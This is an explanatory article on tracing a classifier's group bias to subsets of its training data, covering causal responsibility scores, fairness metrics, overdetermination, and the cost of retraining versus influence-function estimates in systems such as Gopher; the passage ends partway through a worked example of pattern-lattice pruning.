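# Which training data cause a model's bias: causal responsibility, the cost of retraining, and its approximations

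## What does it mean to trace a model's bias to its training data?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", using rules learned from past cases, called the training data. Classifiers are now used in lending, healthcare and policing, and some treat one group of people worse than another. Since a classifier gets most of its behaviour from its training data, we can ask which part of the data causes this difference in treatment.

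Computer scientists call the general problem training data attribution, which *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines as tracing a model's prediction back to its training data. Researchers who work on fairness ask the same thing about many predictions at once. Some training records, taken together, may have made the gap between two groups as wide as it is, and the job is to find them. The word *bias* here means that gap, measured with one chosen fairness metric on people whose records played no part in training. (Statisticians also use "bias" for a systematic error in an estimate, and engineers for a constant inside a model. Neither sense applies here.)

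The most direct test is to remove a group of records, train a new classifier on the rest, and compare its gap with the original classifier's. If the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, the records were responsible for 40% of it. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, call this fraction causal responsibility. Their system, Gopher, presented at the SIGMOD database conference in 2022, searches for small, easily described groups of records with high causal responsibility.

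### Training, loss, gradient and Hessian

Suppose a bank has records of *n* past borrowers. Each record $z = (x, y)$ pairs a borrower's features $x$, such as income, age and savings, with a label $y$, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A binary classifier uses $x$ to make a prediction $\hat{y}$, which is also 1 or 0. The prediction depends on the classifier's parameters $\theta$, which are adjustable numbers. Logistic regression, Gopher's default model, has one weight per feature plus a constant. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and the constant, converts the sum to a probability, and predicts 1 when the probability exceeds one half.

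Training means choosing $\theta$. A loss function $L(z, \theta)$ gives each record a penalty that grows as the prediction for it gets worse, and the training algorithm looks for the parameters with the smallest average penalty:

$$\theta^* = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

This formula has no term for groups or fairness, so a gap between groups is a by-product of fitting the records. Every record has the same weight, $1/n$. Removing some records changes the average and moves its minimum, which can change the predictions, including those about people who had nothing to do with the removed records.

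A minimal example has four past borrowers, three of whom repaid, and a classifier that ignores their features. Its single parameter, $\theta$, gives every borrower the same probability of repaying, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The loss for each borrower is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. At $\theta = 0$, every borrower has a predicted 50% chance of repaying, and the average loss is 0.693.

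The *gradient* is the slope of the average loss, or how fast the loss rises as $\theta$ rises. In this example it equals the predicted probability minus the fraction who repaid, so at $\theta = 0$ it is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. Because the gradient is negative, the loss falls as $\theta$ rises, so training should increase $\theta$. Working out how far requires the *Hessian*, the slope of the slope, which measures how sharply the loss curve bends. At $\theta = 0$ it is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. If the curve kept bending at that rate, the slope would reach zero after a move of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. At $\theta = 1$ the loss is 0.563, very close to the true minimum of 0.562 at $\theta = 1.10$, where the predicted probability is exactly 75%. A single step using both derivatives misses the minimum slightly because the bend of the curve is not quite constant.

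If we delete one of the three borrowers who repaid and retrain, two of the remaining three repaid, so the best $\theta$ drops to 0.69 and every future applicant gets a 67% chance of repaying instead of 75%. We can do this retraining by hand, but retraining a realistic model for each of thousands of candidate groups of records is impractical. The gradient and the Hessian can also be used to predict where the minimum will move without retraining.

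A realistic model also has many parameters. Its gradient is a list with one slope per parameter, and its Hessian is a square table of how each slope changes when each parameter changes. Pradhan and colleagues consider only models whose loss has both derivatives. They say these include logistic regression, support vector machines (which separate two classes by the widest possible margin) and simple neural networks. Decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions, do not meet this requirement.

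### Three ways to measure the gap

Anyone using a fairness metric must first name the two groups. Here $S = 1$ denotes the privileged group, $S = 0$ the protected group, and $\hat{Y} = 1$ the favourable prediction, which in this example is an approved loan. The table shows 40 invented decisions on test applicants, with men as the privileged group. We assume we know how the refused applicants would have behaved, which a real bank does not know.

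| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 men | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 20 women | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

*Statistical parity* asks for the same approval rate in both groups, whoever would repay. Its other common name is demographic parity, which is the one that Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, use. The bias $F$ is the difference between the two rates:

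$$F = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = \tfrac{12}{20} - \tfrac{7}{20} = 0.25$$

*Equal opportunity* looks only at the applicants who would repay, and asks whether they have the same chance of approval. This is the true positive rate:

$$F = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=0) = \tfrac{9}{10} - \tfrac{6}{10} = 0.30$$

*Predictive parity* looks only at the approved applicants, and asks whether the same share of them would repay:

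$$F = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, S=1) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, S=0) = \tfrac{9}{12} - \tfrac{6}{7} \approx -0.11$$

The same 40 decisions therefore have a bias of 25 points, 30 points or a value below zero, depending on the metric. Pradhan and colleagues count a classifier as biased only when $F$ is above zero, so under predictive parity there would be no bias against women to explain. That is slightly odd, since the value is negative because the classifier held women to a stricter standard. It approved only one woman who would default and refused four who would have repaid. Somebody has to choose the metric before asking which records are responsible, because records that widen one gap may not affect another.

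From here on, a positive $F$ means that the protected group is worse off. Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher*, subtract in the opposite order, so they report the same kind of gap as a negative number.

All three metrics measure statistical association. Other definitions of fairness are causal and require background knowledge about how the data were generated. Pradhan and colleagues say that their techniques work for those too. In practice, researchers estimate the probabilities on a test set and keep it fixed when they remove training records, so only the model changes between measurements.

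### Explaining a gap by features and by data

Most work on explaining models has focused on features, and Pradhan and colleagues show the limits of this approach with an example from income prediction. A developer has a classifier that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. One of its users is a 34-year-old Black woman with a bachelor's degree who has never married and works 40 hours a week in the private sector. The developer expects the classifier to predict that she earns more than $50,000, but it predicts that she earns less. The developer then finds that the classifier also violates statistical parity between women and men.

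The developer then runs one of two standard tools, LIME or SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on inputs similar to one person's data, and uses the coefficients to measure the importance of each feature. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to different sets of other features. In the example, the tool ranks the woman's gender and unmarried status as the most important features.

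A feature-based explanation may correctly show that gender mattered, but it doesn't show why a training algorithm with no built-in preference about gender produced a model that depends on it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which works at test time on a finished model without changing its parameters, from data attribution, which goes back to training. Instead of varying a person's features on a fixed model, data attribution varies the records used to train the model and keeps the people it is applied to the same.

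Gopher's output for the income classifier is a list of *patterns*. A pattern is a conjunction of conditions on features that picks out a subset of the training data, and one near the top of the list covers male spouses who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. The developer can then investigate why men with short working weeks would count as high earners. Pradhan and colleagues state as fact that the data report household income for married people, so a husband can get credit for what his wife earns. An earlier paper, *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), says more cautiously that the income figure "could be household income", because it is the adjusted gross income from tax forms, which depends on whether a couple files jointly. The data also contain more married men than married women. In the raw figures, 30% of men and 11% of women count as high earners, and if the income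 figure is household income, some unknown part of that difference would be an artefact of how couples file their taxes.

A feature-based tool could not have led to this problem, because it lies in the labels of other people's records. The pattern only pointed to a set of records, and someone who knew about tax forms had to explain what was wrong with them. The records behind a gap may contain measurement errors or wrong labels, come from a skewed sample, or accurately record an unfair practice, and the number attached to the pattern does not distinguish between these cases.

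Statisticians have long used the simplest form of data attribution, *leave-one-out*: delete one record, fit the model again, and see what changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that this requires one retraining per record and overlooks interactions between records. A hundred near-identical records can each look harmless, because the other ninety-nine still bias the model when one is deleted. Gopher therefore removes whole subsets. Pradhan and colleagues give two further reasons for choosing subsets that a pattern can describe: a raw list of records would overwhelm the reader, and the causes of bias tend to be systematic, arising from how the data were collected or selected, so that they affect recognisable kinds of people.

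Patterns also recover some of the information that data attribution usually loses. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that feature attribution does not show where in the training data a model learned its decisive features, while data attribution does not show which aspects of the training examples matter. The paper links a prediction to particular regions of training images. A pattern such as "married, male, federal employee" is a cruder equivalent for tabular data. It names features of the training records, not of the person who got the prediction.

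### The three data sets

*German Credit* describes 1,000 people who took loans from a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, using 20 features for each person. The task is to classify each person as a good or bad credit risk. The sensitive attribute, which defines the groups compared for bias, is age, and younger borrowers are the protected group.

The *Adult* dataset describes 48,842 people who answered the US Current Population Survey of March 1994, with 14 features for each person. As in the developer's story, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The sensitive attribute is gender, and women are the protected group.

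The *Stop, Question and Frisk* dataset comes from the NYPD's public records of street stops, *Stop, Question and Frisk Data*. Pradhan and colleagues use 72,548 of these records, and the task is to predict whether officers frisked the person they had stopped. The sensitive attribute is race, and the favourable prediction is "no frisk". According to NYCLU's *NYPD Stop-and-Frisk Activity in 2013* (2014), a federal court in 2013 described the NYPD's stop-and-frisk practice as "indirect racial profiling".

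Adult and German Credit have long been standard datasets in fairness research. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 500 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118 of them and German Credit in 35. They also found defects in German Credit. It contains only people the bank had already judged creditworthy, and its compilers added extra bad credits to even out the two classes. It also stores sex and marital status in a single variable, one value of which covers women who are married, separated or divorced as well as single men. Many researchers have extracted "sex" from this variable anyway, so a pattern in German Credit that includes the condition "female" does not reliably pick out women.

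Besides the tax forms, Adult's income threshold of 50,000 dollars is a weak point. Ding and colleagues traced the data back to the original survey and found that this was the 76th percentile of income in the United States in 1994, but the 89th among women. Nearly all the women are below the threshold, and an ordinary logistic regression classifies 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 85% of people overall. Ding and colleagues also rebuilt the data with different thresholds between 6,000 and 70,000 dollars and trained a new model for each. The violations of statistical parity and equal opportunity changed substantially with the threshold.

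## How is a subset's causal responsibility defined?

Pradhan and colleagues formalize the test of removing records and retraining. Let $F_{\text{before}}$ be the bias of the original classifier and $F_{\text{after}}$ the bias of one retrained without a subset $T$ of the training data. The learning algorithm, fairness metric and test data stay the same. The *removal effect* is $F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}$, which is negative when removing $T$ reduces the bias.

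The subset is a *root cause* of the bias if

$$0 \le F_{\text{after}} < F_{\text{before}}$$

In words, deleting the subset has to narrow the gap, and it must not reverse the gap so that the privileged group comes off worse. The subset's *causal responsibility* is minus the removal effect divided by the original bias:

$$R(T) = \frac{F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}}}{F_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, if a classifier approves 62% of the men and 42% of the women in a test set, then $F_{\text{before}} = 0.20$. If deleting a subset of the training data and retraining changes these rates to 55% and 47%, then $F_{\text{after}} = 0.08$. The removal effect is −0.12, and $R = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6$, so the subset was responsible for 60% of the gap. It is a root cause because 0.08 lies between 0 and 0.20. If the gap had grown to 0.26, $R$ would be −0.3, meaning the deleted records had been reducing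 the gap.

The score does not depend on how the gap closed. In this example, seven of the twelve points came from men losing approvals and five from women gaining them. A removal that cut the men's rate to 50% and left the women's at 42% would also have $R = 0.6$, although the women would be no better off. The score does not depend on accuracy either. In the extreme case that Pradhan and colleagues describe, deleting all the training data leaves a classifier that guesses at random and has no bias. Its gap is zero, so $R = 1$, but naming all of the data as the cause does not explain the bias. This is one reason they rank patterns by responsibility per unit of support instead of by $R$ alone.

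### Scores above 1 and gaps close to zero

Pradhan and colleagues state that $R$ is always below 1. That isn't quite right, and the same formula in another form shows why:

$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{F_{\text{after}}}{F_{\text{before}}}$$

When $F_{\text{before}}$ is positive, $R$ is below 1 only if $F_{\text{after}}$ is also positive. If the gap closes exactly, $R = 1$, which the definition of a root cause allows. If removing the subset leaves women two percentage points ahead, $F_{\text{after}} = -0.02$ and $R = 1.1$, although the subset is no longer a root cause. A statistical parity gap can range from −1 to 1, so an original gap of 0.20 in principle allows scores from −4 to 6.

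Overshooting matters because Gopher's formal definition of the best explanations does not require them to be root causes. Suppose that deleting one pattern takes the gap from 0.20 to −0.15, and deleting another of the same size closes it exactly. The first pattern has $R = 1.75$ and ranks higher, but the classifier retrained without it is nearly as unequal as the original, with men now worse off. It therefore helps to check the sign of $F_{\text{after}}$ as well as the score.

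Absolute values avoid this problem. Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*, present FairDebugger, a system that does a similar job to Gopher's for random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. They define a subset's contribution to the bias as

$$\varphi(T) = \frac{|F_{\text{after}}| - |F_{\text{before}}|}{|F_{\text{before}}|}$$

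The sign runs the opposite way, so a negative $\varphi$ means that the bias fell, and a subset with a negative $\varphi$ is a "responsible subset". In the loan example $\varphi = -0.6$. As long as the gap keeps its direction, $\varphi$ is simply $-R$. The two scores diverge when the removal reverses the gap, as this table shows for an original gap of 0.20:

| Gap after removal | $R$ | Root cause (Gopher)? | $\varphi$ | Responsible subset (FairDebugger)? |
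|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | yes | −0.6 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | −1 | yes |
| −0.02 | 1.1 | no | −0.9 | yes |
| −0.15 | 1.75 | no | −0.25 | yes |
| −0.25 | 2.25 | no | 0.25 | no |
| 0.45 | −1.25 | no | 1.25 | no |

Surve and Pradhan also bound $\varphi$ too tightly, strictly between −1 and 1. It equals −1 when the bias vanishes and reaches 1 or more when the bias at least doubles. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) keeps the formula for a later system, FUME, but drops the bound. It also changes the formal terms, calling the score an "attribution" and a subset whose removal reduces the bias an "attributable subset".

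The absolute-value version treats a gap in either direction as bias. In the table of 40 loan decisions, predictive parity had a value of −0.11, which is no bias under Gopher's definition but a violation of size 0.11 under FairDebugger's. However, $\varphi$ doesn't show the direction of any remaining gap. A $\varphi$ of −0.9 could mean that women are still two points behind or that men are now two points behind. From here on, "responsibility" means $R$, which keeps the direction.

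Both formulas divide by the original gap, so both become unstable when that gap is small. If a gap of 0.01 grows to 0.03, $R$ is −2. Halving the gap gives $R = 0.5$ whether it started at 0.40 or 0.01, though hardly anyone would care about a gap of 0.01. The score is undefined when the original gap is zero, which is reasonable because there is no bias to explain.

A small test set makes this worse. With 100 men and 100 women, a single changed decision moves the statistical parity gap by 0.01. That changes $R$ by 0.05 if the original gap was 0.20, but by 0.5 if it was 0.02, so a subset could look half responsible by chance. Reporting the removal effect next to $R$ helps, because that effect is in percentage points and doesn't grow when the original gap is small.

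### Two subsets that produce the same gap

Suppose that two branches of a bank, A and B, made the same mistake and recorded women's late repayments as defaults. A classifier trained on the bank's records learns that women often default, and its gap is 0.20. If we delete branch A's records, branch B's records still show the same inflated default rate, so the retrained classifier is almost the same and its gap is 0.19. Deleting only branch B's records also leaves 0.19. If we delete both, most of the false defaults are gone and the gap drops to 0.04. The scores are:

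$$R(A) = \frac{0.20-0.19}{0.20} = 0.05, \qquad R(B) = 0.05, \qquad R(A \cup B) = \frac{0.20-0.04}{0.20} = 0.8$$

The separate scores add up to 0.1, but the joint score is 0.8. This happens for the same reason as in the example of the four borrowers, where the classifier's one parameter matched the average repayment rate. Deleting half of the records does not change an average if the remaining half has the same average.

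The cut-off between approval and refusal also makes subsets interact. Suppose that A and B each lower certain women's predicted chance of repaying by 8 percentage points, and the classifier approves anyone above 50%. Women who would have 55% without either subset have 39% with both. Deleting one subset raises them only to 47%, so they are approved only if both are deleted. Women who would have 62% without either subset have 46% with both. Deleting either subset raises them to 54%, so they are approved whether one or both are deleted. If most of the affected women were in this second group, A, B and their union could each have a responsibility of 0.8, and the separate scores for A and B would add up to 1.6.

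So the responsibility scores of two subsets need not add up to the score of the two combined, even when the subsets have no records in common. Pradhan and colleagues mention this when they compare their work with tools that search for parts of the data on which a model performs badly. Those tools can rely on model error being additive, since the number of mistakes on two separate groups of people is the sum of the mistakes on each.

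Dividing the 0.8 between the branches requires another rule. If we delete A first, A gets 0.05 and B gets the remaining 0.75, and if we delete B first, the numbers swap. The Shapley value, the rule from game theory that SHAP applies to features, averages over the possible orders and gives each branch 0.4. Pradhan and colleagues note that several researchers have proposed Shapley values for training data, and that these take a lot of computation because they require so much retraining. Shapley values also don't measure the effect of deleting one branch's records alone. Deleting only branch A's records would remove 5% of the bank's gap, even though A's Shapley value is 0.4.

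Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, so it would have happened without any one of them. The phrase "the cause of the bias" is misleading here, because removing only one branch's records leaves the gap in place, yet the two branches' records together account for most of it. A low score therefore doesn't show that a subset played no part in the bias, and several subsets can have equally high scores. $R(A)$ also depends on the records outside branch A. It would fall further if the bank bought a third branch that had made the same mistake, even though branch A's records hadn't changed.

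A search through patterns can miss such a pair. Gopher's patterns join conditions with "and", so none can specify "branch A or branch B". The search can detect the joint effect only if a broader pattern, such as "female", covers both sets of records, and that pattern will usually also include many correct records.

### How close a subset is to being decisive

Before Gopher, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) had already treated responsibility as a matter of degree, using a measure designed with overdetermination in mind. The paper starts from the simple counterfactual test, in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. A version of this test goes back to Hume. In the paper's election example, if Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes for Mr B counts as a cause of his victory, because he would have lost if any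 one of those voters had voted the other way. If he wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference, so none counts as a cause. The same problem arises with branches A and B.

Chockler and Halpern build on a definition of cause by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows for *contingencies*, or hypothetical changes to other facts. In the 11–0 election, each voter counts as a cause, because that voter would have been decisive if five of the others had switched sides. The degree of responsibility depends on how many such changes it takes:

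$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this one fact. Each winning voter in a 6–5 election needs no other changes and has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election the degree is 1/6, and in a 1001–0 election it is 1/501. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. By the simple test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's throw becomes decisive, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. Contingencies need some restriction, however, or too many things become causes.

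Billy's throw is not a cause and has degree 0, even though the bottle's breaking would depend on it if Suzy didn't throw. Halpern and Pearl exclude it by also requiring that the throw still break the bottle when the steps in between keep their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and take Suzy's throw away, the bottle stays whole. This works only if the causal model includes whose rock hit the bottle. In a cruder model, which includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes. A classifier that minimises an average loss is more like the cruder model, because all of its training records act on the parameters at once.

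To apply the score to the two branches, we need an outcome that is either true or false, such as "the gap is larger than 0.10". Deleting only A's records leaves the gap at 0.19, so the outcome is still true. Under the contingency that B's records are already deleted, deleting A's lowers the gap from 0.19 to 0.04 and makes the outcome false. This contingency involves one change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and so is B's.

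The degree of responsibility depends on the threshold we choose for the gap. If the outcome were "the gap is larger than 0.195", deleting either branch alone would change it, so each would have a degree of 1. If the outcome were "the gap is larger than 0.03", even deleting both would not change it, so each would have a degree of 0 when these are the only two subsets considered. $R$ needs no threshold because it is calculated from the size of the gap.

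Branch A scores 0.05 on one measure and 1/2 on the other because they measure different things. The first, $R$, is the share of the gap that would disappear if the bank deleted only A's records, which is what someone considering that deletion needs to know. The 1/2 means that A is one change away from being decisive, which is more useful to an auditor looking for causes that mask one another. But it doesn't measure how far the gap falls below the chosen threshold. Both branches would still have 1/2 if deleting them together had brought the gap to 0.09 or to zero.

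Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, brought this score to databases, where the candidate causes are rows of data and the effect is a surprising answer to a query. In their main example, a user asks a film database for the genres of all films by directors named Burton. The user is thinking of Tim Burton and expects fantasy and horror, but the answers also include "Musical". The film *Sweeney Todd* is one cause of this, with a score of 1/3, because the answer would depend on it only after we deleted two other rows, those for the directors David Burton and Humphrey Burton. All three directors' rows also score 1/3, while *Manon Lescaut*, a film by Humphrey Burton, scores 1/5. With three directors near the top of the list, the user can see that the query matched three different people. As with the tax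 forms in the Adult data, the ranking only directs attention to certain records, and a person has to see what is wrong with them.

Single rows get very small scores when many rows have the same effect. Suppose each branch has 500 interchangeable records, and the gap falls to 0.10 only when 900 of the 1,000 are removed. Each record then becomes decisive only after 899 others are removed, so its score is 1/900. Finding the smallest set of other changes can also be hard. For queries that use no table twice, Meliou and colleagues proved that the problem is either solvable in polynomial time, meaning the work grows moderately with the size of the database, or NP-hard, meaning no known method avoids explosive growth in the work, depending on the form of the query. With a classifier, we would also have to retrain to check each candidate set.

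The database work also treats missing rows as causes, which deletion cannot test. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2009), in *Why so? or Why no?*, had already adapted the definition of a cause to cover answers missing from a query's results as well as those present. In the 2010 version, the cause of a missing answer is a missing row, and its score depends on how many other rows someone would have to add before adding that row produced the answer. Bias can come from missing records too. If a bank rarely lent to self-employed women, its data contain few examples of such women repaying, and deleting records cannot show how more examples would have changed the classifier. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that adding suitable records can reduce bias, but leave the search for them to future work.

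None of these scores measures moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which seem necessary for a moral judgement. They also separate responsibility from *blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought all ten rifles equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, an $R$ of 0.05 or 0.8 does not show whether the staff of branch A knew, or should have known, that late payments were going into the files as defaults.

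### What is causal about causal responsibility

In Gopher, "causal" refers to the intervention on the training set. The developer deletes the records and keeps the learning algorithm, the available features and the test data the same, so any difference between the two gaps must come from the deletion or from randomness in training. The developer can compare the two outcomes directly by training one classifier with the records and another without them. Most causal research can't do this because, for example, a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time.

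Correlation is weaker evidence of causal responsibility than intervention. Branch A's records contain many women marked as defaulters, so a search for suspicious correlations would flag them. Only retraining the model without those records shows that deleting them alone would barely reduce its bias.

The causal claim is strong, but it covers only the effect of certain records on one model's gap, given the other records and one learning algorithm. It doesn't explain how the records came to be as they are. Deleting a subset also changes the number of records, the balance between men and women, and the repayment rate in each group. Any of these changes could have moved the gap, and the claim doesn't separate their effects.

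Gopher can also update records instead of deleting them. It makes the same change to every record in a subset, such as adding eight hours to the working week, and estimates what the bias would be after retraining. An update keeps the number of records constant, so a subset's responsibility score can depend on whether its records are updated or deleted. For the two branches, correcting the false defaults would keep the women's records available to the classifier, while deleting the records would leave it with less evidence about women.

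"Causal" has a different meaning in *causal fairness*, which concerns whether the protected attribute itself influences the classifier's decision, for example whether an applicant would have got the loan if she had been a man. Testing this requires assumptions about how gender affects other features, such as occupation and working hours. Surve and Pradhan call group fairness and causal fairness "orthogonal". Their systems measure group fairness, as Gopher does by default.

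Suppose a classifier uses only income, and approves 62% of men and 42% of women because the men earn more. A subset of its training data may well have a causal responsibility of 0.6 for that statistical parity gap. Whether the classifier is unfair in the causal sense depends on why the men earn more, and on whether a lender may use an income difference with that origin. Retraining can't answer either question. With a causal measure of fairness in place of $F$, the same deletion experiment would show how much a subset contributes to the influence of gender on decisions, but the result would depend on the assumptions behind that measure.

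Other systems for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data do use causal assumptions of this kind. *CausalExplain* (Ashkari and Rezig, 2025), demonstrated at the SIGMOD database conference, uses causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. It returns a list of conditions that describe the subsets of training data behind a model's prediction. This output resembles Gopher's list of patterns, but Gopher explains a gap between groups across a whole test set and needs no graph. An explanation that uses a causal graph can be wrong if an arrow is missing or points the wrong way. $R$ avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on a graph, and anyone can check a reported value by deleting the records and retraining the classifier.

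## Why is retraining for every subset too costly, and how is the search narrowed?

One retraining is enough to check a reported score. Finding the subset with the highest score takes far more work, because every candidate needs its own retraining:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{price of one retraining} \times \text{number of candidates}$$

A small model may retrain in seconds, but there are far too many candidate subsets to retrain for each one. Gopher replaces retraining with faster estimates. It also prunes the list of candidates because, as Pradhan and colleagues point out, testing every possible pattern would be infeasible even with estimates.

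### The number of candidates

A training set of $n$ records has $2^n$ subsets, because each record can be in or out. German Credit has 1,000 records, so its number of subsets has 302 digits. Even counting only subsets of exactly 50 records, there are about $10^{85}$.

*Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) addresses a related problem. When a user complains about the result of a database query that relies on a model's predictions, the task is to find the smallest set of training records whose deletion would resolve the complaint. Brute force could again require $2^n$ retrained models. The paper proposes two heuristics that reduce this number to one proportional to $n$.

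There are far fewer patterns than subsets, but the number of patterns still grows exponentially with the number of features. If each record has 20 features with 4 possible values each, a pattern can leave each feature out or fix it at one of its 4 values. That makes 5 options per feature and $5^{20} - 1$ patterns, or about 95 trillion. Surve and Pradhan estimate the search space to be on the order of $2^p \times d$ for $p$ features with $d$ values each, which would be only about 4 million here. Their estimate is too low because the value of each feature in a pattern can be chosen separately.

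Most of the 95 trillion patterns match no record. Each record matches about a million patterns ($2^{20}$, one for each choice of which features to include), so 1,000 records can match at most about a billion. Retraining a billion times is still infeasible, and each additional feature doubles this upper limit.

Gopher's search considers far fewer. Pradhan and colleagues timed it on German Credit as they allowed longer and longer patterns:

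| Conditions allowed | Candidates | Search time | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.03 s | 1.0 ms |
| 2 | 371 | 0.24 s | 0.6 ms |
| 3 | 2,770 | 1.59 s | 0.6 ms |
| 4 | 13,625 | 17.5 s | 1.3 ms |
| 5 | 36,704 | 269 s | 7.3 ms |
| 6 | 62,955 | 1,472 s | 23.4 ms |

These are Gopher's times when it uses estimates. If it had retrained the model for each candidate, at one second each, the last row would have taken 17.5 hours instead of 25 minutes.

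The time per candidate also rises steeply after four conditions. A likely reason is that the algorithm compares every pair of patterns at one level to see which it can merge, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patterns. The estimates are probably not the cause, since longer patterns cover fewer records. Four conditions is a reasonable limit, and Pradhan and colleagues use it for their main German Credit results.

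### The price of one retraining

The Adult experiment shows when estimation starts to pay. Pradhan and colleagues used a very small neural network, with a single layer of 10 nodes, and retraining it without one subset took over 10 seconds. Gopher needed about 1,800 seconds to compute the gradients and the Hessian in advance, and then 56 seconds to find the top three patterns. The total of 1,856 seconds would have paid for about 186 retrainings at 10 seconds each. With fewer candidates than that, plain retraining would have been faster. (The true break-even point is slightly lower, because each retraining took somewhat more than 10 seconds.)

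Most of that computing time is needed only once. If the developer repeats the search with a different minimum support, the gradients and the Hessian stay the same, so the new search takes another 56 seconds, about as long as six retrainings. Retraining for 2,770 candidates, the number German Credit had with three conditions, would take nearly eight hours.

Pradhan and colleagues also timed the methods on German Credit, averaging over 30 runs. Influence functions, which predict the effect of a deletion from the gradients and the Hessian, were typically more than 100 times faster than retraining. When the subset was at most 10% of the data, they were up to 10,000 times faster. The advantage held when the researchers duplicated the dataset to reach 1.6 million records.

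These ratios leave out the precomputation, which on Adult took as long as 180 retrainings. But the comparison favours retraining in another respect, because each new model started from the old model's parameters. These were already close to the right answer, so training finished sooner than it would have from scratch. This made retraining about as fast as one of the estimates, a single step of gradient descent. Pradhan and colleagues concluded that both methods were too slow for the main search.

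For a neural network, that head start can also affect the result. The loss may have several minima, and a model that starts near the old minimum may stay there even if training from scratch would have reached a different one.

Exact retraining is the right choice when there are only a few candidates or the model takes little compute to train, because it measures each subset's effect instead of estimating it. A bank that suspects branches A and B needs three retrainings: without A, without B and without both. An auditor with ten named groups needs ten, one without each group. Retraining is also the natural last step after a search. Pradhan and colleagues selected patterns using Gopher's estimates, then retrained the model for each pattern they reported, so their published bias reductions are measurements.

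If training involves randomness, the developer may have to retrain several times for each subset and average the results. For a large language model, even a single retraining may be too expensive.

### Gopher's search on a small example

Gopher takes its search method from frequent itemset mining, a set of techniques for finding products that shoppers often buy together. The method relies on the fact that adding a condition to a pattern can never increase its support. If 3% of a bank's borrowers are self-employed, then at most 3% are self-employed and female.

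Patterns form a *lattice*, a diagram with one-condition patterns on the first level, two-condition patterns on the second, and so on. Lines connect each pattern (the child) to its parents, the shorter patterns that combine to make it. The table shows a search through a small lattice, using 1,000 training records from an invented bank and a minimum support of 5%.

| Pattern | Support | $R$ | $R$ / support | Result |
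|---|---|---|---|---|
| female | 40% | 0.30 | 0.75 | kept |
| under 30 | 20% | 0.40 | 2.0 | kept |
| renting | 20% | 0.40 | 2.0 | kept |
| no savings | 30% | 0.15 | 0.5 | kept |
| self-employed | 3% | – | – | too small |
| female, under 30 | 9% | 0.45 | 5.0 | kept |
| female, renting | 10% | 0.42 | 4.2 | kept |
| female, no savings | 14% | 0.20 | 1.4 | dropped: below "female" |
| under 30, renting | 6% | 0.38 | 6.3 | dropped: below both parents |
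| under 30, no savings | 4% | – | – | too small |
| renting, no savings | 8% | 0.12 | 1.5 | dropped: below both parents |
| female, under 30, renting | 4% | – | – | too small |

Gopher starts by creating single conditions from every value of every feature, using "equals", "less than" and "greater than". It can put numerical values into bins first, which reduces the number of conditions and avoids near-duplicates such as "hours < 40" and "hours < 42". It then drops every condition whose support is too low, including "self-employed".

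Next, Gopher merges patterns that differ in only one condition. The four remaining single conditions make six pairs. With real data, it would also skip contradictory pairs, such as "under 30" with "over 50". It drops "under 30, no savings" for low support without estimating its responsibility, because counting the matching records is enough. Any longer pattern that includes both conditions would also fall below the 5% threshold, so this pruning loses no pattern that meets it.

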